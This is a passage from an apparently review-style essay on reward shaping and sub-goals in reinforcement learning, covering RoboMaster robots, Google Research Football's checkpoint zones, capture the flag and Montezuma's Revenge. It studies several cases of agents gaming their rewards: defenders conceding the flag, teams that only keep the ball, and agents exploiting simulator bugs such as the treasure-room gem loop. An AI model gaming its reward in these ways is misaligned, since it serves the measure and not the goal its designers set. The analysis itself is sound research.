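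Reversing the sign would not fully explain that path either. The robot would then gain more by fleeing the hare than by approaching the stag, unless the reward stopped rising once the robot was out of range. The penalty appears twice in the paper, with the same sign each time. The program may have used a different formula, but this is unclear from the paper.

### Three models and a search program

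Zhang and Rosendo trained three models for 2,000,000 episodes using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. Model 1 gave each robot a copy of the same network and a dense reward, based on its distance from the stag at every step. Model 2 used the same kind of reward, but one network controlled both robots by choosing among 25 pairs of moves. Model 3 gave each robot a copy of the same network, as in Model 1, but used a sparse reward, given only when a robot could attack an enemy. All three models gave an extra reward when both robots attacked the stag.

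Model 1 reached the highest average reward, Model 2 came close after about 1.2 million episodes, and Model 3 ended a little lower. Zhang and Rosendo conclude that the sparse reward made learning harder. Model 3's estimates did improve more slowly, but comparing average rewards is weak evidence when the models earn reward for different things. Even the sparse reward was given for reaching a position, so none of the three models shows how the robots would have played if they had been rewarded for winning.

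The main experiment set Model 1 against a non-learning program that used a variant of A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path on a map. Zhang and Rosendo modified A* so that the robot stopped once the stag was in range and kept a safe distance from the hare. They placed the four robots at random, ended each match when a team reached a two-against-one position, and counted successes over 100 matches. They repeated this process several times.

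| | A* variant | Model 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in creating a two-against-one position | 89–94% | 13–24% |
| Computing time | about 100 milliseconds | hours of training |

Even the lowest figures in the two ranges add up to 102 percent, so some matches must have counted as successes for both teams, although each match was supposed to end at the first success. This can happen because range works in both directions. If two blue robots are in range of one red robot, and the other red robot is in range of one of those blue robots, each team has two robots against one. Zhang and Rosendo do not say whether this happened, but such a position would count as a success for both teams without giving either an obvious advantage.

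They conclude that a well-chosen goal can make a learning algorithm unnecessary, which is reasonable for the task they tested. Once the designer has chosen which enemy to approach and which to avoid, the rest is largely path-finding on a known map, which A* was designed to do. The learned policy had to discover the walls for itself. It also trained against enemies placed at random, and the paper doesn't say whether they moved, so the policy may never have faced a pursuing opponent in training. Its low score could reflect poor training as much as any general weakness of learning.

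### Whether the position wins matches

The contest between A* and Model 1 measured how often each program reached the designers' sub-goal, a two-against-one position, but not whether reaching it was a good plan. Zhang and Rosendo give no figures for matches won. They link the position to winning only through the argument about identical robots, which leaves out missed shots and the chance that the other enemy joins in. A better test would have played full matches between a team trained to reach the position and a team trained to win.

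The risk is clearer in a later paper on the same contest by a group that included both Zhang and Rosendo. In *Trade-off on Sim2Real Learning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) sent one robot against two enemies and gave it a reward of 1 whenever it could see both and 0 otherwise. This nearly reverses the 2019 plan, since a lone robot in view of two enemies is likely to be the one outnumbered. The better of their two learning algorithms found a suitable spot after about 15 episodes and kept the robot there. However, the enemies were plastic boxes that could not shoot back, and Huang and colleagues judged the result only by the robot's own reward. Each plan succeeded by its own measure, so the results don't show which would win more matches.

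Hu and colleagues did measure wins, and their results give the 2019 plan some indirect support. They rewarded robots for damage (0.02), destroying an enemy (3) and winning the match (20), then tested them against three scripted opponents. The easy opponent attacks the nearest robot, the middle one attacks the robot with the least health, and the hard one sends both its robots against the robot with the least health. The best of three learning algorithms won 93 percent of matches against the easy opponent, 62 percent against the middle one and 41 percent against the hard one. The two-against-one attacks may explain the drop from 62 to 41 percent, but the hard opponent also chose better firing positions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those attacks.

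Hu and colleagues also show trained robots besieging a single enemy, although the robots were not rewarded for reaching that position. Robots may therefore be able to learn the tactic from rewards based on damage and wins. These robots still had a lot of help from the designers, because a separate program calculated four good firing points at each step and the robots only had to choose a point and a target. The simulator can also reward wins alone, but Hu and colleagues do not compare that reward with the one they used.

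Designers can reward robots for sub-goals and still judge them by the outcome of the contest. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had two teams race to complete a structure when there were only enough parts for one. They gave a small reward for each correctly placed block and a larger one for completing the structure, so that robots would not leave it unfinished. Their basic method succeeded in 73 percent of contests in the training simulator but only 43 percent in a more realistic one, where robots' moves took varying amounts of time. Counting correctly placed blocks might have hidden some of that failure. They did not test the completion reward alone, so the value of the block reward is unknown.

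### Capture the flag

Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, trained an agent with and without shaping and compared the results by the game's own score, a comparison missing from the RoboMaster work. In their simulated game for marine robots, an attacker tries to take a flag from the defender's base and bring it home, while the defender tries to tag the attacker first. They trained only the defender, which scores as follows.

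| Event | Defender's points |
|---|---|
| Defender tags the attacker before it takes the flag, or the attacker leaves the field | +2 |
| Defender tags the attacker after it takes the flag | +1 |
| Attacker takes the flag | −1 |
| Attacker brings the flag home | −2 |
| Attacker tags the defender, or the defender leaves the field | −2 |

The plain reward was 50 times these points. Kliem and Dasgupta then added a penalty for approaching the edge of the field, a bonus for approaching the attacker, or both. They describe their shaping as potential-based, but their printed formulas calculate the added reward from the distance itself, not from a change in a state's score. If the program used those formulas as printed, the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged did not apply.

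With shaping, the defender learned faster against both an easy attacker that followed a fixed route and a harder one that dodged. Its final score stayed about the same or fell slightly against the easy attacker, but fell by about 20 percent against the harder one. Doubling the slope of the shaping rewards removed that loss but made results against the easy attacker worse.

The two shaping rewards also interfered with each other. Against the harder attacker, a defender with both scored worse than one with either alone, because the bonus for closing in on the attacker often led the defender out of bounds, losing it two points each time. Making the edge penalty about twice as large as the bonus could fix this. The same defender might have looked successful if measured by how closely it chased the attacker.

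Some of the reported gains in training speed are less reliable than they seem. With the DQN algorithm and the easy attacker, the defender's best score under the plain reward was 12, after 400,000 training steps. With both shaping rewards, it scored 22 after 50,000 steps, which Kliem and Dasgupta count as an 87.5 percent saving in training time. But 22 was the best score from eight checks, and by 400,000 steps the defender's score had fallen to −4.

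In another experiment, they rewarded the defender for saving energy by standing still or holding its course. Against the harder attacker, its score was 50 to 60 percent lower than with the other shaping rewards. The defender learned to wait beside its flag, let the attacker take it, and tag the attacker on the way out. This earns the defender −1 and then +1, for a total of 0, whereas tagging the attacker earlier would have earned 2. In the two-a-side version of the game used in *SPLASH!* (2025), only flags brought home decide the winner, so letting the attacker take the flag and then stopping it would not count against the defender's team.

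## Google Research Football: paying for the ball's advance through ten zones

Football tests a designer's plan more fairly than the RoboMaster experiments did, because goals decide the match and are easy to count, whatever rewards a team trained on. Google Research Football, released in 2019, simulates the game with realistic physics. Learning programs control one team and a built-in program controls the other. A full match lasts 3,000 steps, and at each step a player takes one of 19 actions, such as running in some direction, passing, shooting or sliding into a tackle.

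The simulator offers two rewards. SCORING is sparse, giving +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. CHECKPOINT adds a bonus for moving the ball towards the opposing goal, on the assumption that getting closer leads to goals. Teams that train with CHECKPOINT normally receive SCORING as well.

### Ten zones and a rule for long shots

The designers divided the opponent's half into ten zones according to distance from the goal. A team earns +0.1 the first time in an episode that it has the ball in each zone, so the bonuses add up to at most 1, the same as the reward for a goal. A team keeps its bonuses if it loses the ball.

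A team that takes the ball through the three outermost zones and then loses it has earned 0.3. On its next attack, those three zones add nothing, but reaching the fourth adds 0.1. If the team scores from there, it gets 1 for the goal and 0.6 for the six zones it never reached.

The designers added this last reward to avoid discouraging long shots. Without it, a goal from outside the zones would earn 1, while a goal after a run through all ten would earn 2. An agent with a good chance from long range would have reason to keep the ball and collect bonuses first. Adding the uncollected bonuses at the first goal makes both goals worth 2.

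A user found an unforeseen fault the following year. In *What are possible rewards when checkpoints are enabled?*, a thread on the simulator's mailing list, Januszewski (2020) described 32 episodes of random play that began close to an empty goal. Moving forward on the first step earned 0.9, because having the ball near the goal also earns the rewards for the zones further out. Four times, a single step earned 2.0, the correct amount for a goal scored before any bonus has been collected. But some other first actions earned nothing, although the player started in the same place.

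Anton Raichuk, one of the simulator's designers, replied that the program checks who has the ball every 100 milliseconds. A player who received the ball and passed it backwards between two checks did not have it at either check, so the team got no bonus. Raichuk leaned towards leaving the fault alone, because a fix would have meant releasing a new version and rerunning all the experiments. The fault does little harm to a team that goes on to score, because the team receives any missing bonuses with the goal.

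### The 2019 benchmark

Google's researchers trained three algorithms with each reward and tested them in full matches against the built-in opponent. The learning program controlled one player at a time, and the simulator chose which one. The researchers trained each combination of algorithm and reward five times, changing only the random seed. They also tuned the algorithms' settings separately for each reward.

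They measured the average goal difference per match, which excludes the zone bonuses. As measures of playing strength, these four results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the effect of the zones varied.

| Algorithm | Opponent | Training steps | SCORING alone | With CHECKPOINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | hard | 500 million | −0.47 | 3.15 |
| PPO | easy | 50 million | 0.09 | 8.71 |
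| Ape-X DQN | easy | 500 million | 8.16 | 7.06 |
| IMPALA | easy | 20 million | −0.01 | −1.00 |

PPO (proximal policy optimization) gained the most. It adjusts the policy directly in small updates, using recent play that it then discards. After fifty million steps of play, or about 17,000 matches, PPO with SCORING alone barely did better than draw with the easy opponent. If a beginner scores only once in many matches, that goal affects only a few updates before PPO discards it. The zones gave PPO something to learn from in every match where the team moved the ball forward.

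Ape-X DQN estimates Q-values, stores past play in a large memory, and trains repeatedly on the most surprising moments. It can learn many times from one lucky goal, which may be why it did not need the zones. It did slightly worse with them, although a gap of 1.1 goals over five seeds could partly be chance.

IMPALA collects play from many copies of the agent at once and, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly. After 500 million steps against the hard opponent, the zone bonuses had turned a narrow average defeat into a win by about three goals. After 20 million steps against the easy opponent, the team did worse with the bonuses than without them. It may have learned to push forward but not yet to shoot or defend. The reward would have done little to discourage this, because a team that collects all ten bonuses and loses by one goal earns 0, the same as a team that draws without entering a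 zone.

The benefit therefore depended on how well an algorithm learns from rare goals and on how long training continued. Testing the zones with only one of these algorithms would have been misleading, as experiments by Booth and colleagues suggest.

### A long shot against a safe advance

A long shot earns the agent its uncollected zone bonuses only if the shot goes in. This matters most when an episode is a single attack that ends as soon as the team scores or loses the ball, as in many of the simulator's practice scenarios.

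Suppose the agent can choose between two ways of attacking. It can shoot from outside the zones and score 30 percent of the time, or it can advance safely through all ten zones, after which it scores only 5 percent of the time. With SCORING alone the long shot is worth 0.30 and the advance 0.05. With CHECKPOINT, and ignoring discounting, they are worth

long shot: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.6
safe advance: 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.05.

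The long shot produces six times as many goals but earns much less reward, because the agent forfeits all ten bonuses when it misses but keeps them when an advance fails. An agent that learns perfectly from this reward will choose the advance.

If a shot scores with probability p and advancing leads to a goal with probability q, the agent should shoot only when 2p > 1 + q. An advance that never leads to a goal is still better than a long shot with less than a 50 percent chance of scoring. Shooting from closer helps only a little. An agent that has already collected three bonuses and scores 30 percent of the time expects a total of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.81 if it shoots, which is less than the 1 it would get from a full advance without a goal.

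As in the corridor, a smaller bonus would fix the example. If the ten bonuses totalled B, the long shot would earn 0.3(1 + B) and the advance 0.05 + B, so the shot would earn more if B were below about 0.36, or 0.036 per zone. The largest safe bonus depends on the two scoring probabilities, which a designer is unlikely to know before training. Potential-based shaping would avoid the problem by subtracting the bonuses when the attack ended.

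### The same choice over a full match

In a full match the team attacks many times but can collect each bonus only once. With n attacks, and again ignoring discounting and the opponent's goals, the two policies are worth

long shots: 0.3n + (1 − 0.7ⁿ)
safe advances: 0.05n + 1.

The term in brackets is the probability of scoring at least once, which is when the long-shooting team receives its bonuses. With one attack, the values are 0.6 for the long shot and 1.05 for the advance, as before. With two, they are 1.11 and 1.10, so the long shot is slightly better, and with 20 they are about 7.0 and 2.0. If teams could collect the zone bonuses again on every attack, the advance would stay ahead, by 21 to 12 after 20 attacks.

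Because the bonuses add at least 0 and at most 1 to a match, they cannot make a policy look better than one that outperforms it by more than a goal per match. Two teams that score in almost every match both collect nearly the full bonus, so it hardly affects the choice between them. The bonus can still mislead weak teams, or teams facing a strong defence, when policies differ by less than a goal per match.

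Discounting weakens this protection because the bonuses come early and most of the goals come late. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, used a discount factor of 0.995 for full matches. If an attack takes 150 steps, each attack counts 47 percent as much as the one before. Valued from the first attack, a match of long shots is worth about 1.02 and a match of safe advances about 1.09, so advancing safely is again worth more.

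The best plan in this example, worth about 1.32, is to advance once, collect the bonuses and shoot from long range afterwards. It gives up a quarter of a goal on the first attack and nothing later. But Song and colleagues gave their agents no record of the zones visited, so an agent could not be sure when to switch to long shots and might keep advancing long after the bonuses had run out.

### Teams that only kept the ball

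Song and colleagues also compared the two rewards by training programs to control every player except the goalkeeper. They used six practice scenarios, such as a corner kick, a counterattack, and three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper. Each episode ended when a team scored, possession changed, the ball left the pitch, or 400 steps had passed. Averaged over five algorithms that adjust the policy directly, win rates were higher and steadier with the zones in all six scenarios. The comparison left out two algorithms based on Q-values, which had performed poorly in the harder scenarios, so it doesn't test whether an algorithm like Ape-X DQN needs the zones.

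Each episode was a single attack, so the problem in the long-shot example could have occurred here too. It was less likely because the attackers started in the opponent's half, where some of the bonuses are easy to collect whatever the team does next, and because the trained teams scored often. With the zones, the best algorithm won 97 percent of episodes in the easiest scenario and 71 percent from corners. A team that scores this often would lose reward by switching to an advance that rarely led to a goal.

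In full matches with five players a side, teams that trained on SCORING alone repeatedly learned to keep the ball without moving forward or attacking. Song and colleagues attribute this to conceding goals early in training while rarely scoring any. A team that keeps the ball and draws 0–0 earns 0, which is better than the −1 it gets when it attacks, fails to score and concedes. Once it has stopped attacking, it doesn't score often enough to learn that attacking can earn more.

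The policy that maximizes SCORING is the right one, since SCORING rewards exactly what decides the match, but the agents did not find it. With the zone rewards, all five algorithms won at least 95 percent of their matches. Song and colleagues found the problem less severe with eleven players a side, probably because a goal by chance is more likely with more players. They suggest a curriculum as another solution, but did not test one.

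With the zone reward, all the algorithms settled on much the same style in full matches. One player dribbled and shot while teammates drew defenders away, and in defence players moved forward together to catch attackers offside. Song and colleagues wanted more passing and blamed the lack of variety on training against a single opponent. The reward probably contributed too, because it is the same whether the ball reaches a zone by a pass or a dribble.

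### Training different styles, then rewarding only goals

To build stronger teams, Song and colleagues used shaping rewards to create several styles of play and then removed those rewards. In the first phase, they repeatedly trained a new team against a mixture of earlier ones and added it to the collection. They ran this process several times with different rewards. For a team that presses its opponents, the reward was

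R = SCORING − 0.1 × (distance from player to ball) + (goal difference, on the last step only).

Other rewards were given for completing a pass, winning possession, or making a pass that led directly to a goal. One version gave forwards and defenders different shares of the reward or penalty when a team scored, to encourage them to keep to their positions.

These rewards specify a style of play more directly than the ten zones do, and they can distort play more. The distance term applies at every step and has no cap. One of the five-a-side teams trained with it learned to chase the ball with all four outfield players at once. A reward for each completed pass has a similar weakness, since two defenders can pass to each other for a whole match without approaching the goal.

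In the second phase, Song and colleagues used only SCORING, so that the earlier rewards would not restrict what the teams learned. They trained a main team against the collection, and trained other teams, called exploiters, only to beat the main team. When an exploiter won, it exposed a weakness for the main team to correct. Song and colleagues chose exploiters that had become good at passing as new main teams to develop further.

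This approach uses the designer's ideas only to set a starting style, through a shaping reward. Later training can change anything that doesn't help the team win, but some effects of the shaping reward may remain, because a learner that begins with one style may never try a very different one.

Removing the shaping also didn't guarantee recognisably good football. One main team, which Song and colleagues named GKBug, learned to distract the opposing goalkeeper and score easily. Judging by the name, it seems to have exploited a fault in the simulator. SCORING rewarded these goals like any others.

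The experiment doesn't show how much the first phase contributed, because Song and colleagues did not compare the final teams with teams trained on SCORING throughout. They also intervened by hand to choose which teams to continue with and to correct particularly bad behaviour. They warn that others may not be able to reproduce the full process.

Playing against many opponents revealed weaknesses that playing against only one would have missed. In one series of five-a-side teams, the first beat the built-in opponent and the second beat the first, but the second lost to the built-in opponent. The eleventh beat all the others. Comparing two rewards against a single opponent, as the 2019 benchmark did, can therefore favour a team that has learned only to beat that opponent.

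### Rewarding good defensive positions

The zones are of little use to defenders, who need to know whether they are standing in the right places. Gu, De Silva and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Contextual Information through Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Learning*, built a reward for this from two models used in football analysis. One estimates the probability that the attacking team would control the ball at each point on the pitch. The other estimates how valuable possession at that point would be. For each cell of a grid, Gu and colleagues multiplied the two numbers, and they added up the results to measure the threat:

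threat = Σ (value of possession in the cell) × (probability that the attackers control it).

If possession in a cell near the goal has a value of 0.3 and the attackers would control that cell with probability 0.5, the cell adds 0.15 to the threat. A defender who moves across and reduces the probability to 0.2 lowers the cell's contribution to 0.06. The defenders can therefore get a signal for good positioning even when nobody passes to that part of the pitch.

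Gu and colleagues trained four defenders against six attackers controlled by the game's built-in program. They kept the goalkeeper still so that saves could not hide defensive mistakes. Each episode ended when the attackers scored, the ball went out or either side committed a foul. They trained two versions of the defenders, both with value decomposition networks, an algorithm that learns a Q-value for each player and adds these up to get the team's value. One version received only the goal difference as its reward, while the other also received a reward based on the threat. Each trained for 2 million steps with five random seeds.

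| Opponent | Goal difference per episode, plain reward | Goal difference per episode, with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Medium | −0.23 | −0.12 |
| Easy | −0.12 | −0.07 |

The improvement was largest against the hard opponent. Gu and colleagues point out that the weaker attackers often miss easy chances, so the goal difference is a weaker measure of the defending. The tests used only 32 episodes, which makes the small gap against the easy opponent especially uncertain.

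In an episode that Gu and colleagues examined, all four defenders trained on the plain reward ran at the player with the ball, and another attacker received a pass in the large space behind them with a clear path to goal. The defenders trained with shaping didn't rush forward. The threat reward seems to have discouraged this chasing, while Song and colleagues' pressing reward had encouraged similar chasing. The two studies used different tasks and opponents, so they don't show which style is better, but both teams played the way their designers had rewarded.

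The threat reward may have a loophole. If the program subtracts the threat at every step, the defenders can get a higher total reward by ending the episode quickly, and a foul ends it at once. In a real match, a foul near the goal would give the attackers a free kick, but in this task it would count as successful defending when measured by goal difference. Counting fouls, or continuing play after them, would show whether the defenders had learned to foul to end the episode.

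### The zones in 2026

Researchers still use the ten-zone reward, but not always. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only +1 for a goal and −1 for conceding in three practice scenarios. *HiComm* (2026), a study of communication between players, trains with both goal and zone rewards in a counterattack scenario but reports win rates, which depend only on goals.

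The *HiComm* study notes that the size of the zone bonus doesn't affect the reported win rate. This is true of how it counts wins for a trained team, but a different bonus could change what the team learns, and so how often it wins.

*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) uses the zones to compare methods of predicting what opponents will do. A single attacker starts with the ball and faces a goalkeeper and five defenders, two of them between the attacker and the goal. The episode lasts at most 200 steps and ends early if anyone scores or the attacker loses the ball. The maximum reward is 2.0, with 1 for the goal and 1 for the zones.

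Their method earned a higher average reward than the alternatives over 20 random seeds. But this average includes the zone bonuses, so it doesn't show how often the attacker scored. An average of 1.0 could mean the attacker scored from long range in half its attempts and earned nothing in the rest, or that it went through all ten zones every time and never scored.

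## Montezuma's Revenge: rooms, keys and doors as sub-goals

In Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s game for the Atari 2600, the player explores a pyramid in search of treasure. The first level has 24 rooms, with ladders, ropes, locked doors and enemies that kill on contact. Unlike a football team, which can score without entering any of the ten zones, the player cannot leave the first room without a key.

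The explorer starts near the top of the first room, and the key is at the lower left. To get it, he has to climb down the ladders on the right and go left past a skull. The key is worth 100 points, and opening one of the room's two doors with it is worth another 300. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, put the journey to the key at about 70 decisions, each a choice among 18 actions. The explorer can lose a life if he mistimes a jump.

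The DQN algorithm outscored people on many Atari games but scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. According to *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it failed because its random early play never reached a reward. Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* reports that ordinary algorithms usually score 400 or lower, where 400 is the score for collecting one key and opening one door.

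### One network chooses, another carries out

Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the objects on the screen as sub-goals and divided the work between two networks. The first, the meta-controller, chooses an object, such as a ladder, the key or a door. The second, the controller, then moves the explorer until he reaches that object or the episode ends. The controller earns a reward only for reaching the chosen object, while the meta-controller earns only the game's points. For a state s and a sub-goal g, the meta-controller estimates

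Q(s, g) = points expected while pursuing g + γ · (value of the best choice afterwards).

The discount factor γ applies once per sub-goal instead of once per step, so distant rewards lose less of their value. With γ = 0.99 applied at each step, a reward 70 steps away keeps about half its value. When γ applies per sub-goal, the same reward keeps 98 percent if the agent collects it while pursuing its third sub-goal.

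Kulkarni and colleagues first trained the controller on randomly chosen sub-goals for about 2.3 million steps, then trained both networks together for another 2 million. By the end, the agent earned about 400 points per episode by taking the key and opening a door. In one test run, the meta-controller first chose the key, and the skull killed the explorer. The meta-controller then chose the lower-right ladder, the key and the right-hand door, and the controller reached all three.

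The designers built an object detector for the game and counted reaching an object as success. They marked the chosen object's position on the image that the controller received. The meta-controller had to learn the order of the sub-goals from the score. They wrote that to play the whole game, the agent would need to discover objects by itself, remember past events and be able to abandon a sub-goal partway.

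Dietterich's two-door problem could also arise here. The controller earns the same reward for reaching the key whether the way back is clear or a skull is about to hit the explorer, and the meta-controller can choose the object but not how the controller approaches it.

Sub-goals helped in this experiment, but Kulkarni and colleagues did not try arbitrary locations, so it does not show that keys and doors were the right sub-goals. In another test, the task was small enough to make every state a sub-goal, so the designer did not need to know which state mattered. The agent started in the second of six states in a row and had to reach the sixth before ending in the first, but its attempts to move right failed half the time. The reward was 1 if it succeeded and 0.01 if it failed. Ordinary Q-learning converged on 0.01, while the hierarchical agent averaged about 0.13 out of a possible 0.21.

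### Paying for anything new

A designer can avoid naming sub-goals altogether by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, as some designers have also done in Pokémon Red. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) measures unfamiliarity with two networks. One has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other trains on the screens the agent has seen and tries to predict those numbers. The bonus is the squared prediction error:

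bonus = ‖prediction − target‖².

The error is large for a new kind of screen and shrinks as the agent sees similar screens. The agent therefore gets a large reward when it first enters a new room, which gives it a reason to get past doors even if nobody has told it what a door is.

Later papers quote two average scores for this method, 8,152 and 11,347, both far above 400 and above the average human score of 4,753. But the method needed much more experience than Kulkarni and colleagues' agent. In a comparison in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), it took 50 million steps to make real progress, over ten times that agent's whole training. That paper's own method, which rewards improvement in the agent's predictions instead of novelty, took 20 million.

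A novelty bonus is a shaping reward, and it can change which policy is best. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that jump needlessly or enter dead ends because doing so leads to new states. This distortion weakens as the bonus shrinks, but the bonus also becomes less helpful for exploration. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the fading bonus as one of the method's two serious drawbacks; the other is the method's dependence on how the random network is set up.

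### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

Ecoffet and colleagues blame two further problems for the limits of novelty bonuses. An agent may use up the bonus on the way to a promising place, wander off and then have no reason to return, which they call detachment. Or it may try to return but fail because of the random moves it makes in order to explore, which they call derailment. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps a record of promising places so that it can go straight back to them:

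1. Group similar game states into cells. For each cell, store one saved state and the moves that led to it.
2. Choose a cell, favouring those that look promising.
3. Restore the saved state, without any random moves on the way.
4. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 percent of the time.
5. Store any new cells. If the search has found a higher-scoring route to a known cell, or a shorter one with the same score, replace the old route. Then return to step 2.

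This search trains no neural network. It produces fixed sequences of moves, which fail if an enemy is in a slightly different place. A second phase therefore trains a policy with PPO, starting near the end of a successful run and moving the start back whenever the agent matches the run's score. During this phase the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one, so the policy has to cope with small disturbances. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) had already reached 74,500 points with this kind of backward training, using a human player's run where Go-Explore uses runs it finds itself.

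Ecoffet and colleagues tried two ways of defining cells. The first shrinks the screen to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey and puts screens that then look identical in the same cell. The second uses facts the designers chose: the explorer's position, the room, the level and the rooms where he found the keys he is holding. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues repeated the comparison with an improved version that adjusts the shrinking automatically.

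| | Shrunken-image cells | Hand-given cells |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms found by the search, 2019 | 35 | 238 |
| Searches that finished level one, 2019 | 57% | 100% |
| Frames needed to finish level one, 2019 | 640 million | 58 million |
| Average score after training, 2019 | 43,763 | 666,474 |
| Average score after training, 2020 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |

The scores exaggerate the value of the facts supplied by hand. Every level after the third is nearly identical to it, so an agent that can finish level three can keep scoring until the time limit. Without that limit, one agent from 2019 completed 1,441 levels and scored 18 million, compared with a human record of 1.2 million. The number of rooms found is a better measure of exploration. The cells that used those facts found about seven times as many rooms with half as many frames.

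### Knowledge that guides the search

The designers' knowledge also affected which cells the search chose. In the 2019 version with hand-given cells, the probability of choosing a cell was proportional to

0.1ᴸ × (1 + 10k + 0.3h + 0.1v),

where L is how many levels the cell is behind the furthest one reached. The value of k is 1 if the search has not yet reached the same spot with more keys, and 0 otherwise. The numbers of unexplored neighbouring cells to the sides and above or below are h and v. If two cells on the same level have no unexplored neighbours, the one with the most keys yet seen at its position is 11 times as likely to be chosen as one that the search has already reached with more.

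This preference for keys guides the search but is not a reward. In the second phase, the agent learns from the game's points alone, so it gets no extra reward for collecting keys. If the designers had been wrong about keys, the search would have wasted time, but the policy with the highest return would have stayed the same. The search can still affect which policy the agent finds, because training starts from the runs found by the search.

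In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues compared using hand-made cells to guide exploration with using the same cells to give bonus rewards. In their test, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf. An agent that earned a bonus for visiting rarely seen cells found no successful run in a billion frames, while Go-Explore found them reliably in a fiftieth as many. The researchers attribute the failure mainly to derailment, where an agent fails to get back to promising states it has already reached. Go-Explore's ability to restore saved states therefore probably mattered more than the absence of a bonus.

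Recording the keys in each cell also keeps Go-Explore from discarding states it may need. According to Lintunen and Machado, finishing level one takes at least three of the four keys and visits to at least 15 rooms, and the player must save two keys until the third-to-last room. But opening any door earns points immediately. If cells recorded only the explorer's position, a state in which he had used a key on an unnecessary door would score higher than one in which he still held it. Go-Explore would keep the first and discard the second, although only the second might lead to the end of the level. When cells also record keys, the two states belong to different cells and Go-Explore keeps both.

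The game's points can also mislead by rewarding a bug. A series of actions traps the explorer in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 image-based searches that finished level one in 2019, the best run exploited this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed such runs before training by checking which level each had reached, so even the version without cells defined by hand relied on some knowledge of the game. The version with hand-defined cells had this problem less often because it selected cells on the furthest level more often.

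### Scores in 2026

These scores are several years old. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports the highest recent average without hand-made cells. Its trained policies averaged 196,312 points over ten runs, and the best run reached 263,111. The average is more than four times Go-Explore's score with image cells, but only about a ninth of its score with hand-made cells.

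Mhammedi and Cohan's search uses a group of explorers that act at random. When one dies, the program restarts it from the position of the living explorer with the most points, and breaks ties using the prediction error from Random Network Distillation, a measure of novelty. Novelty no longer counts as a reward, but the search failed without it. For the second phase, they cut each successful run into ten segments at moments when the game awarded points, so the stages came from the game. They still had to add a rule by hand that treated a newly discovered bug as a death, so that the search could not exploit it.

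Go-Explore in these experiments and Mhammedi and Cohan's method both need a simulator that can restore earlier states. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, plays a single continuous stream of games without restoring earlier states. Like the 2016 agent, it has one network that chooses sub-goals and another that carries them out, but it finds its own sub-goals. It learns five features of the screen that change slowly during play and whose values tend to differ between parts of the game that are hard to travel between. For each feature, it trains one skill to raise the value and another to lower it. The choosing network learns from the game's points and can pick any of these ten skills or a single action.

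Wayfarer's median score over five runs was 5,108, compared with 2,524 for DreamerV3, a strong general-purpose agent, and 0 for Rainbow, an improved DQN. Wayfarer's median is slightly above the human average, but its mean without the most extreme runs was 4,327, slightly below the human average. Some skills from the first room, such as going right and down ladders while avoiding skulls, also worked in rooms the agent had never seen. A hand-made sub-goal tied to a particular key would not transfer this way.

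Lintunen and Machado object that giving an agent its sub-goals assumes what the agent should discover. Others still do so. *TopoExplore* (2026), for example, uses cells based on level, room, keys and position, and a door detector set by hand to a particular colour.

### Sub-goals that no route avoids

A sub-goal is unavoidable if the agent cannot win without reaching it. The key in the first room is unavoidable because both exits are locked. No winning route skips the key, so a one-time bonus for taking it cannot steer the agent away from such a route. But in football, the zone bonuses can favour a slow advance over a long shot that would produce more goals.

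Even this bonus can change the best policy when winning is uncertain. Suppose a careful approach gets the key 90 percent of the time but leaves the explorer badly placed, so that he finishes the level only 30 percent of the time. A quicker approach gets the key 60 percent of the time and finishes 40 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for finishing and a bonus b for the key, and ignoring discounting, they are worth

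careful: 0.3 + 0.9b
quick: 0.4 + 0.6b.

The careful approach earns more once b exceeds a third, although it finishes less often.

Doors are riskier sub-goals than keys, because opening a door uses up a key. The agent has to open some doors, but rewarding every door would encourage it to use keys it needs later. The designer has to know most of the level's solution to choose which doors to reward.

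The program also has to recognise the objects. Go-Explore (2019) located the explorer by searching for a shade of red that appeared only in his image, and detected a new room when his position shifted suddenly from one side of the screen to the other. It identified the keys he was carrying by matching their shape in the inventory display. These methods were easy to write, but each required someone to study this particular game.

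A sub-goal can also seem unavoidable when it isn't. In Pitfall!, another Atari game on which Ecoffet and colleagues tested Go-Explore, a player who enters a room from the right can get past the hazards in the middle without crossing them, by losing a life and reappearing on the left. The researchers knew this and let episodes continue after a death so that the search could use the shortcut.

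## StarCraft II: build orders, ordered sub-tasks and damage rewards

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players build bases and armies and fight in real time. Workers gather the minerals and gas needed to make buildings and soldiers, and a player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Each player controls one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. A game usually lasts 10 to 30 minutes and requires thousands of decisions.

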